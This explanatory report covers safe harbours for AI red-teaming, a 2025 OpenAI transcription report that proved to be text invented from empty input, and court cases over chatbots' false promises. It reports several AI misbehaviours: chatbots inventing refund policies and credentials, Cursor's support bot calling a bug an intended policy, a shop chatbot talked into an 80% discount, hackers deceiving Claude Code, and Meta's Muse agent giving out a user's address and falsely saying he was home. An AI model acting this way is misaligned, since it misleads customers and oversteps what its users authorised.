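Most people who test chatbots are more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threat of losing an account already discourages useful research. AI companies' usage policies forbid many of the inputs that safety testers have to try. Breaking a usage policy also breaches the terms of service, and companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Reid Southen, a film artist who co-wrote the paper, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could produce close copies of film scenes.

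A ban does more damage in AI research than in some other fields. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and outsiders can read many social media posts, but the leading AI models require an account and give their answers in private. A researcher who loses access over one project may have to abandon others that depend on the same model. Longpre and colleagues add that some researchers respond by choosing safer topics or sharing their results only with close contacts. Researchers who know someone at the company seem to get better treatment. Longpre's team drew these observations from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, which are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

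Security researchers are better protected than AI safety researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for research on AI safety. Anthropic's rules make the same distinction. Its bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. Anthropic asks people to email such reports to a separate address, but its promise not to sue is for research into vulnerabilities, so someone who reports a jailbreak can't be sure that the promise covers her.

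### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits if they follow the company's disclosure policy. A "technical" safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The paper's definition of good faith extends the Justice Department's beyond security to any unwanted behaviour that the company's usage policy normally forbids, so it would include the student.

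The 2024 proposal was voluntary. In a later paper, 34 authors, including Longpre, wanted to make the protection compulsory. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, says they called for providers to be required to offer safe harbours.

In January 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith testers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also waives any terms of service that would interfere with the research, and agrees to confirm that a tester acted in good faith if someone else sues her. The promise about technical protections addresses part of the problem that the Copyright Office had declined to fix, because the company that could bring a claim under section 1201 agrees in advance not to.

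HackerOne's separate explanation, *Safe Harbor*, goes beyond what many companies offer. It says that a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to accepted standards of security research, and the company may not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. This is quite different from Anthropic's "sole determination". In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty in May 2026, the AI safe harbour entry is blank.

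Companies don't have to adopt the HackerOne statement, and adopting it doesn't widen a programme's scope. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so even if Anthropic had adopted it, Cathedral would have had no protection from the suppliers. A company that adopts it sets aside its terms only "on a limited basis", and the statement includes no procedure for restoring an account that an automatic filter has closed. Its definition of good faith requires research to serve mainly the safety or security of the AI system or the people who use it. An applicant rejected by an employer's AI system doesn't use the system, so a company could argue that a test on her behalf falls outside the promise, though that would be a narrow reading.

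*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes protection with more conditions. The paper is mainly about auditors with deep access to a company's private information, but its safe harbour would also cover independent researchers. Testers would be protected from lawsuits and account bans only if they worked under published rules, disclosed responsibly and did not take or misuse sensitive data. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions, and their compliance could be judged after the event. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of an audit.

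This version best suits a dispute like Cathedral's because it requires evidence of how much data the agents took. It would also be harder on Cathedral than HackerOne's wording, since Cathedral would have to prove its restraint. A well-funded company with complete logs can do that, but the man who was promised a refund on his coat and took two screenshots might find it harder. The conditions should probably be lighter for people who only use a public chatbot.

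Companies can act without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they publish explicit permission to test, provide channels for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who report flaws. Those people have some leverage, since Transluce's disclosure policy makes an exception for companies that retaliate.

### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Companies object that criminals would also claim good faith. Most people who ask a chatbot to write malicious software are not researchers, but any of them could claim to be once the company notices. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. The hackers had made a similar claim to the model, saying that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

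The objection is fairly weak as an argument against legal protection. The proposed safe harbours depend on what a tester does, so lying about motives gains an attacker little. The hackers who used Claude Code would not have qualified under any of these proposals, because they broke into organisations without permission and stole data. An attacker is also unlikely to report a theft to the company promptly and in full.

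The objection is stronger against protection from account bans. A company has to decide whether to suspend an account while someone is still using it, long before any report arrives. With some dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon, the harm may be done once the model answers, and even a good report later can't undo it. No company should have to leave such an account open because its owner says she is a researcher.

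Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions. A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits check researchers' identities in advance and decide who gets protected accounts. Or it could keep suspending suspicious accounts but give the owners a reason and a transparent way to appeal. Vetting in advance seems right for the most dangerous tests. It also takes the decision away from the company, which might prefer friendly researchers, as long as the company doesn't choose the vetters for their friendliness.

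An appeal is cheaper and would help more people. A university might vouch for the student with the discounts, but nobody is likely to vouch for the man with the coat. If the shop closes his account after he complains, he needs someone there who will read his explanation and can reopen the account.

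## Data leak or invented text: a report to OpenAI in 2025

On 29 May 2025 a security researcher who posts as requilence emailed OpenAI to report that one of its products seemed to be showing him answers meant for other people. OpenAI's contact file for security reports listed an email address as well as the link to Bugcrowd, so this was an official route. He got an automatic reply, wrote again on 10 June and heard nothing. On 15 July, 47 days after his first email, he published a warning without technical details, and OpenAI's security team answered the next morning. The team told him that nobody's conversations had leaked and that the model had received an empty input and made the text up.

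The product was gpt-4o-transcribe, a model that turns speech into text, and requilence had sent it recordings close to the limit of 1,500 seconds (25 minutes). He got back texts in several languages on subjects unrelated to his recordings, instead of a transcript or an error message. Some read like replies to questions he hadn't asked. The most convincing was a financial report on a company in Kazakhstan, with Cyrillic headings and calculated ratios.

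He tried to rule out invention by asking ChatGPT for the same report with web search switched off. ChatGPT answered that it had no such statements in its training data, and he concluded that the original must have come from another user's session with web search on. But the test was weak, because a model has no reliable record of what it learned from. A model that declines to make up figures when asked for them may also still make them up when it has no question to answer.

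Soon after the warning appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter who had seen similar output in 2023 suggested that an empty input was the cause. "No, definitely not the empty string hallucination bug," requilence replied, insisting that the company and its figures were real. A few hours later, Winston Howes, who works on security at OpenAI, said the commenter was right. A copy of the discussion survives on the site frontpage.

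When requilence compared the figures with public filings, they didn't match, and most were suspiciously round, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000. He accepted the explanation, added it to his page and apologised for describing the problem wrongly.

### How a model answers an empty question

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how likely every possible token is, given everything before it, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

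P(first token) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Normally, the user's question comes before the model's response and influences every token. Without a question, the model starts with a token that texts often begin with, then continues from its own words. The resulting text makes sense even though its subject is arbitrary. For example, if it starts with "Financial analysis of", a company's name is likely to follow, and then headings, revenue and ratios.

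OpenAI's software also converts audio into tokens. According to Howes, the number of tokens doesn't depend strictly on the length of the recording, so a recording within the time limit could exceed the token limit. When that happened, the software discarded the whole input without an error message.

Researchers have produced the same effect on purpose. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) includes samples that GPT-4 generated from an empty prompt in late 2023, one about travel to Mars and another about police officers who cover up for each other. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?* (2026), Kwon and Zou prompted 16 openly available models with short phrases that name no topic, such as "Actually,", or with punctuation alone. They collected 256,000 texts, most of them coherent, on subjects including law and finance.

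Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the hidden markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. With the template, the models often asked what the user wanted. The same model can respond sensibly in a chat window and ramble when software sends it an empty prompt. This is another reason requilence learned little from his check with ChatGPT.

The replies to unseen questions also have an explanation. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models invented users' questions, then answered them when the researchers fed them back. The team made four million pairs of questions and answers this way. These were not OpenAI's models, but the experiment shows that a model can invent text that looks like half of a real person's conversation.

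### Telling a leak from an invention

The suspicion was still reasonable, because a real leak can look just like this. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe one that Google discovered on 23 September 2025 in Vertex AI, its service for running AI models. Some of Google's internal servers mishandled one type of web request, so the answer to one request could be sent as the answer to the next. The flaw affected Claude and other models from outside Google. Google fixed the service for Claude within three days and for all affected models by 28 September.

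The text may also come from the model's training data. Kwon and Zou found working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts in some of Llama's output. Such links can be a privacy problem even when no other user's session has leaked.

Several tests help to separate these explanations, but an outsider can run only some of them.

| Test | Who can run it | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
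| Search the server logs for the suspicious text | Only the company | A long, distinctive match in another customer's session is strong evidence of a leak |
| Trace the reporter's own request | Only the company | The record shows what the model received, such as an empty input |
| Compare the details with real records | Anyone, if the records are public | False details suggest invention, but true ones don't prove a leak |
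| Repeat the request with known inputs | Anyone with access to the product | A pattern shows what triggers the fault |

Comparing the Kazakh company's figures with public sources could not have confirmed a leak, because the model could have learned any correct public figures in training. If the figures were private, requilence would have had to ask the company to check them.

Repeating the request is more useful. He could have sent recordings on a known subject, each a little longer than the last, until the strange text appeared, then sent a text model an empty request and compared the results, as Howes later suggested. A tester with two accounts can also put an unusual sentence into one and watch for it in the other. If the sentence appears there, the leak is real, but if it doesn't, there could still be a rare leak.

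Even careful outsiders can be unable to tell whether a model has leaked data or invented it. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes how the company, which makes tests to tell people from bots, deliberately triggered an error in Google's Gemini and got back what looked like another user's programming notebook. Its researchers had sent nothing about programming, and they found no matching text online. But the notebook loaded a software module that doesn't exist, and it contained predictions from a model whose training had apparently failed. Those mistakes suggest that Gemini invented the text, though people also leave broken code in their notebooks. Google couldn't reproduce the fault and concluded that the text might be a hallucination. hCaptcha thinks that is possible but can't confirm it.

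A company can do much better. As hCaptcha points out, the company probably stores either users' prompts or hashes of them, which are short codes calculated from the text, and can check whether anyone ever sent a particular long prompt. A hash usually helps only if the text is identical. The company also has to search before it deletes its records. If it kept them for 30 days, a reporter who waited 48 days for a reply, as requilence did, might get one after the records were deleted.

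### The cost of not answering

Unlike Hacktron, which could prove its access to OpenAI's code without OpenAI's help, requilence couldn't prove or disprove his suspicion. OpenAI could, so it had a stronger duty to answer him. An automatic reply arguably satisfies a promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, but it gives the reporter no information. One sentence would have been enough: "Your recording reached the model as an empty input, and the text came from no other user."

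Without that sentence, he told the public to avoid sharing sensitive content with OpenAI's models. The alarm was false, and he deserves some of the blame for being so certain, but OpenAI had seven weeks to prevent it. One commenter compared the post to getting customer support from Google by reaching the top of Hacker News, and added, "The real audience for this post is OpenAI, not you." Posting publicly worked overnight, and other researchers will have noticed.

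The delay also left a real fault in place for longer than necessary. A business that sent in a long meeting recording could have received invented text instead of a transcript, with no warning. It is unclear when OpenAI fixed the fault. requilence wrote that OpenAI had told him on 16 July that the fix was already live, while Howes wrote in the discussion that his team was still working on one. Howes may have meant the better error messages that he also promised.

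Answering everyone is difficult. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its reward programme for open-source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Many were invalid, and Google had complained in March about reports of bugs that AI had invented. A company could ask everyone who reports a possible leak for the time of the request, the account and the full output. Staff can search for these details quickly, and reports without them can wait.

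### Why he avoided the bounty platform

requilence used email because he believed that reporting through Bugcrowd would forbid him to publish anything, even after a repair. Others had made this complaint before. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Culafi, a journalist at TechTarget, that the nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted". She thought the public should hear about risks that OpenAI chose not to fix.

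He was mostly right about the wording, which remains strict. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, as they stood in June 2026, make every report the company's confidential information unless the programme's own rules provide otherwise. The finder needs the company's consent to publish, even if the company has rejected the report. For new public programmes, Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure, in which the company commits to letting the finder publish an agreed account after the repair. The finder still needs explicit permission, and may not publish by default if the programme's rules are silent or ambiguous.

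OpenAI's own rules were milder. In July 2024 OpenAI asked finders to keep quiet until its security team authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Its November 2025 policy asks them to keep quiet during the repair and offers to agree on a timetable for publication afterwards. OpenAI staff wrote in the Hacker News discussion that they are happy for researchers to publish once a flaw is fixed, and both Hacktron and Parameter have since done so. Most finders will therefore not be permanently barred from publishing, but they still need OpenAI's consent.

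That dependence matters most when the company decides that nothing is wrong. If OpenAI had closed requilence's report on Bugcrowd as a hallucination, he would still have needed permission to publish it, even though there was no repair to wait for. If OpenAI had been mistaken, its users might never have found out. *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), an anonymous researcher's comparison of five bounty platforms, finds only one, HackerOne, with a clause that lets finders publish without consent. The clause applies after 180 days without a timetable from the company, and the researcher doubts that it covers rejected reports.

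Bugcrowd advises people to report findings outside a programme's scope directly to the company if they want to keep the right to publish them. OpenAI's bounty excluded hallucinations, so emailing the report to OpenAI was consistent with this advice.

Bugcrowd might not have got him a better answer anyway. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a report of a data leak that was closed as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. Bugcrowd had triaged the report, and OpenAI had not seen it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw only after PromptArmor had published.

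### A similar report that OpenAI rated critical

The closest comparison is the report of leaked personal data for which OpenAI paid $2,000. Adam Uzonyi, who reported the flaw, wrote the account of it as a draft research paper dated July 2026. Readers could easily mistake it for OpenAI's own account because it appears on Bugcrowd's website next to OpenAI's name and the top priority rating.

Uzonyi was using ChatGPT normally when an answer appeared to include a stranger's medical information. His first report was closed as "not reproducible" and his second as a duplicate. He then sent a third, marked urgent. OpenAI later reopened the case because a broader internal review had confirmed a technical fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions".

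Uzonyi's page contradicts itself about whether OpenAI confirmed that the text was another user's data. In the abstract, he writes that it did. Further down, he writes that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the text contained any personal or health information. The second version is more believable because it weakens his own case. OpenAI acknowledged output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information", fixed the underlying fault and paid him. The payment is good evidence of a serious fault, but it doesn't prove that anyone's medical records leaked.

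Uzonyi wants companies to check their own records before they close any report that contains specific personal data. He also argues that a language model would be unlikely to invent such details coherently. The Kazakh financial report is a reason not to rely on that argument, but his recommendation is sound without it. Detailed text may be false, but the company can search its records for the details.

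### Who decides what kind of flaw it is

OpenAI's rules put leaked data and hallucinations in separate reporting channels. OpenAI has since added a safety bounty, but it asks people who find a way to access data beyond their permissions to use the security bounty instead. Separate forms help reports reach the right staff, but someone looking at a strange text can't know which form is correct, and the answer may be in logs that only the company can read.

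A company's first label can also be wrong. When Truffle Security reported a Gemini-related flaw, Google first filed the report as "intended behaviour" and later classified it as a tier 1 vulnerability, according to The Stack's news story *Banks*.

A company should therefore treat the reporter's choice of form as a guess, and categorize the report only after someone has investigated. If the category changes, staff should move the report themselves rather than close it and ask the reporter to resubmit it. Until staff know whether a possible leak is real, they should respond as urgently as if it were, because an unnecessary log search does much less harm than a leak that continues.

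The clothes shop whose chatbot showed a customer what looked like a stranger's order can look up the order number in a minute. If the order exists and belongs to another customer, the shop has to stop the leak and notify that person. If there is no such order, the chatbot probably invented it, and whoever maintains the chatbot has to find out why. In either case, the shop still has to tell the customer who wrote in where her parcel is.

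## False promises to customers: Air Canada and later chatbot cases

When OpenAI's speech model invented a financial report, requilence lost some time and had to apologise. But an invented refund policy can cost a customer hundreds of dollars, because people book flights and buy coats based on what a chatbot tells them. The best-known ruling on who should pay, from February 2024, concerns Air Canada's discount for people travelling after a death in the family.

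### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form, according to a screenshot quoted by tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page, where the airline ruled out claims after travel.

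Moffatt booked the flight out for $794.98 (in Canadian dollars, like the other Canadian sums below) and, five days later, the flight home for $845.38. An airline employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt sent in the form on 17 November, before flying home, and sent the airline emails about it that winter.

On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot. It was a good report of a flaw because anyone at the airline could compare the chatbot's answer with the web page. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. But the employee also pointed out the link to the correct page, and the airline still didn't pay the refund. It later said it had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt had not accepted.

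### Why Air Canada lost

Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer. Tribunal member Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt had to prove five things.

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because Moffatt was its customer.
- The statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
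- Air Canada made the statement carelessly. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline answered that the right information was one click away, but it couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check the chatbot's answer against another page.
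- The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is his interpretation, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. He answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

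Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and two bereavement fares with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Based on the fares and taxes Rivers lists, the damages should have been $670.88, but he made two arithmetic errors of $10 each.

### How much weight the ruling carries

The tribunal is the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, according to Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case*. Rivers decided the case from documents, without a hearing, and an employee represented the airline. Meghan Higgins, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, says the judgment applies only to this case. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

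The reasoning is also thin on the question that matters most for AI, whether the company took enough care with its chatbot. Sookman, who wrote a textbook on computer and internet law, regrets that nobody explained how the chatbot worked. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but the company had not been careless. Sookman also cites a Canadian Bar Association magazine's report that the chatbot did not use AI.

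A higher court reached a similar result in May 2026, though under a different law. The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, and has published the judgment. Aesthetify's managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors without a specialist qualification. When asked three plain questions about their titles in April 2025, the company's chatbot called them specialists each time, twice in fields where no such title exists, and ended each answer by offering an appointment.

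Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, so the chatbot's answers weren't the company's own conduct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this because Aesthetify ran the chatbot and could control what it said. The judges compared the chatbot to software that generates contracts, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled on in 2021. They also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, because a company that expected such distrust would hardly have installed one. The ruling isn't final, since the court allowed an appeal.

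The Hangzhou Internet Court in China had reached the opposite result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. City News Service reported that when he objected, the app replied that if the information was wrong, "I will compensate you 100,000 yuan", and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. The court held that an AI system has no legal capacity and can't express an intention to be bound. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the judges found no demonstrable harm.

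Rivers and the Hangzhou court agreed that a chatbot isn't a legal person. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were the airline's, while the court concluded that nobody had made a promise. The facts partly explain the difference. Air Canada's chatbot gave false information about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt spent money because of it. The Chinese user already doubted the answer when the app offered him compensation, and no reasonable person would expect compensation for every error an app makes.

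DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable American decision. But under AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, a company sued over harm from an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

### Cursor, BMW Toronto and a British shop

In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when one user asked customer support, "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and there was no such policy. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, Sam had invented a restriction, so nobody wanted the company to honour it, and users cancelled their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell corrected the statement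 on Reddit, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

The customers had reported a real fault, and the bot had told them it was intentional. A company that lets a bot answer its incoming messages can lose other reports the same way, including reports of security vulnerabilities.

*BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) summarises a CBC News report on the Toronto case (the $5,000 is in US dollars). Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW back to BMW Toronto. In an exchange of texts, "Quinn" offered him $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. Soon afterwards a salesperson phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was a mistake and that the dealer would pay $20,000 at most. The dealer reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it. Its sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot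 to treat the debt as the purchase price. The chatbot had negotiated a price rather than explained a policy, and the dealer had withdrawn the offer before Giacomelli handed over the car.

The British case differs in the customer's behaviour. In February 2026 the owner of a small shop asked for legal advice in an anonymous Reddit post, which Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. According to the owner, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until it reached 80% and the chatbot produced a code. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 anyway and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Nobody has published the customer's version, and no court has ruled on the case.

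### When a chatbot's words make a contract

Misrepresentation law compensates people for relying on a false statement. A customer who wants the promised price itself usually has to show there was a contract, which requires an offer and acceptance of the same terms.

Giacomelli would have had some trouble showing that he accepted the offer. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, he replied to it by asking for $28,000, and Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". A counteroffer normally ends the original offer, so on a strict view the two sides had agreed either on $28,000 or on nothing yet. A lawyer who spoke to CBC thought it reasonable to believe there was a deal, because the chatbot had arranged the meeting. The dealer could have replied that the deal was still to be made at that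 meeting.

A contract can be valid even if no employee approved it. Ohio's version of a uniform American law, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, provides that a person and an "electronic agent" can form one. The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), recommends a similar rule in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which countries may adopt. Under the model law, a system's output normally counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the output was unexpected. The question of who is bound also arises when an AI agent makes a commitment on a customer's behalf.

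The company may also object that the chatbot had no authority to offer the deal. A customer can't see the chatbot's actual authority, which is what the company allowed it to do. Apparent authority depends on what the company's own conduct would lead a reasonable customer to believe. BMW Toronto let Quinn discuss prices by text under a human name, so a customer could well assume that Quinn was allowed to make offers. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours gives much less reason to think so. Hinojosa believes courts can apply apparent authority to chatbots without treating them as legal persons.

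Finally, a customer can't take advantage of an offer he knows is a mistake. If the clothes shop's chatbot offers a £200 coat for £2, the customer should realise that something has gone wrong. Under an optional rule for automated systems in UNCITRAL's model law, the customer may not rely on an output if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

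### An honest customer, a manipulator and a tester

Giacomelli was an honest customer who didn't know he was texting with a chatbot. The price was about a third too high, but the offer was plausible because a dealer might agree to clear a customer's loan to keep his business. The dealer would have struggled to show that Giacomelli should have noticed the mistake.

The man with the coat might not be entitled to a refund, even though he was honest. He had already bought and worn the coat when the chatbot promised him one, so he didn't spend anything because of the promise. In English and Canadian law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and he gave nothing. If he had asked first and bought the coat because the chatbot said he could return it after wearing it, his position would be much like Moffatt's. The shop might still choose to pay him, since one coat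 costs less than a long dispute.

The British customer has a weak claim. He spent an hour talking the chatbot into an 80% discount, which gave him good reason to doubt that the shop agreed, and the rejected code was a further warning. He could argue that haggling is legal and that the shop took his deposit, but that might help him with a 10% discount and hardly with one of 80%. Hinojosa wants businesses to bear the risk of their chatbots' promises, because they choose and supervise the chatbots while customers can't tell which promises are authorised. This is a strong argument for customers who believe the chatbot, but it doesn't help someone who has good reason to doubt the promise. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for answers that a user provokes with loaded questions.

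A researcher who tests the shop's chatbot without intending to buy has no claim for damages, because she didn't rely on what it said or lose anything. If she places an order to see whether the system accepts the price, she may look like a buyer, but she knows the price is a mistake. She should cancel the order at once and explain the test in her report.

### Whether a report helps later customers

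Her report may still help later customers who receive the same false promise, because they arguably have a stronger claim once the company knows that its chatbot is making it.

If a company accused of carelessness had never heard of the fault, it can argue that it tested its chatbot properly, as Sookman suggests Air Canada might have argued. After a specific report, it can't easily claim to have taken reasonable care if it left the chatbot to answer the same question. By 8 February 2023, Air Canada had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. If the chatbot was still giving the same answer in March, a passenger who relied on it then had a better case than Moffatt.

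A report also makes it harder for the company to argue that the chatbot's promise was unexpected. UNCITRAL's optional rule protects only a company that could not reasonably have expected the output. In California too, a dated report would weaken a company's argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

Even after a report, later customers have to show that they relied on the promise and lost money. Moffatt won without any earlier report, and the Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible without needing to find it careless. A report should matter most against a company with good evidence of testing, or in a country like China, where, according to Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the provider's conduct decides such cases and an error alone isn't enough. The report also has to be specific, since a shop learns little about false delivery dates from a warning about refunds on worn clothes.

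Later customers also have to know that the report exists. If the researcher sent it privately, a person with a small claim will probably never hear of it. The researcher can help by keeping a dated copy and publishing it after the company fixes the flaw. If she publishes earlier, anyone who reads about the false promise and then seeks it out will know it is a mistake, which weakens their claim.

German law allowed Verbraucherzentrale NRW to sue over misleading statements without having to show that any patient had believed them, and consumer-protection regulators elsewhere have similar powers.

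### What the company should do

If the clothes shop confirms that its chatbot promises refunds on worn clothes, it should have a person take over all refund questions from the chatbot that same day. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the association's warning letter, then brought it back with an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". A filter like this is a reasonable stopgap, but it can miss the same claim in other words, so someone has to test the chatbot with many versions of the question.

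Aesthetify repaired its chatbot, but the court issued an injunction anyway, with fines of up to €250,000 for a breach. The company had refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for repeating the claims, so the court still saw a risk of repetition. The judges also cited the easy repair as proof that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the false answers before launch. Companies shouldn't delay repairs to avoid creating such proof, because more customers would be misled in the meantime.

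Repairing a chatbot also does nothing for customers who already have a false promise. Anyone who relied on the promise keeps their claim after the repair, and such claims can arrive months later. A passenger who bought a ticket the day before Air Canada corrected its chatbot would still have expected to have 90 days to send in the form. Most security patches protect everyone once they are in place, and there may be no harm to put right if no attacker found the flaw first, whereas a chatbot gives its false promise to ordinary customers until it is repaired.

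The shop therefore has to search its past conversations. At 20 false promises a day, as in the earlier example, about 600 people will have received one within 30 days. The wording will vary, so a search for one sentence won't find them all. Staff could collect every conversation about returns, use a language model to pick out likely promises, and read those themselves. They could then compare the dates with orders to see who bought something afterwards.

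Next, the shop should contact these customers without waiting for complaints. What it owes them depends mainly on what they did after reading the promise.

| Customer's situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Has not acted on the promise | Correct it promptly and apologise |
| Bought something or spent money because of it | Honour the promise, or offer to undo the purchase and repay all costs |
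| Knew it was a mistake or manipulated the chatbot | Refuse, explain why and return any payment |
| Was testing and reported the flaw | Thank them and tell them when the repair is ready |

Correcting a false promise quickly saves money, because a customer who gets the correction before buying anything has usually lost nothing. In doubtful cases, a small business should probably pay if the sum is modest. Air Canada paid more than the $650.88 it owed in damages, and lawyers still cite its defence. BMW Toronto also paid the full price, but only after a journalist called, so other customers may decide to go to the press first.

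Pinsent Masons points out that if another company supplied the chatbot, the shop may be able to recover some of the cost from that company. The customer shouldn't have to wait for the two businesses to settle this.

The lasting fix is to remove the chatbot's control over prices and policies. BMW Toronto now lets only employees present buyback offers and tells customers when they are dealing with AI, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) recommends matching a system's authority to the risk, so that a chatbot may book appointments but needs human approval for a binding offer. Discount codes should come only from the ordering system, which was the only part of the shop that worked properly in the British case.

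Giving a chatbot accurate documents doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Aesthetify said its supplier had trained the chatbot only on the company's website text and standard answers, which contained no false claims about the directors, but the chatbot still invented titles for them. Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page. The shop's chatbot should therefore show the approved paragraph on worn clothes word for word, add nothing, and pass anyone who wants an exception to an employee who can grant one.

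## A sale agreed without the seller's knowledge: Meta's Muse, 2026

A shop decides what its chatbot may offer, and usually pays if the chatbot offers too much. People now also have their own AI agents, which deal with others on their behalf. In late September 2026, one such agent, Meta's Muse, agreed to sell a keyboard on behalf of Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. Muse accepted a low price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and told the buyer waiting outside that Robb was home, though he was out and knew nothing about the sale.

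### The evening of the pickup

Meta had launched Muse in the US on 8 September as a personal agent that can act in a user's other apps and keeps working after the user closes it. Robb listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle his listings for the day. He told the Associated Press that he "went into it like a guinea pig" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, also published by Fortune).

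The times come from a message that Muse sent Robb late that night. Robb posted a screenshot of it, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38, so the false reply may have kept him waiting another 11 minutes. He gave Robb a negative rating. Muse had also sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account.

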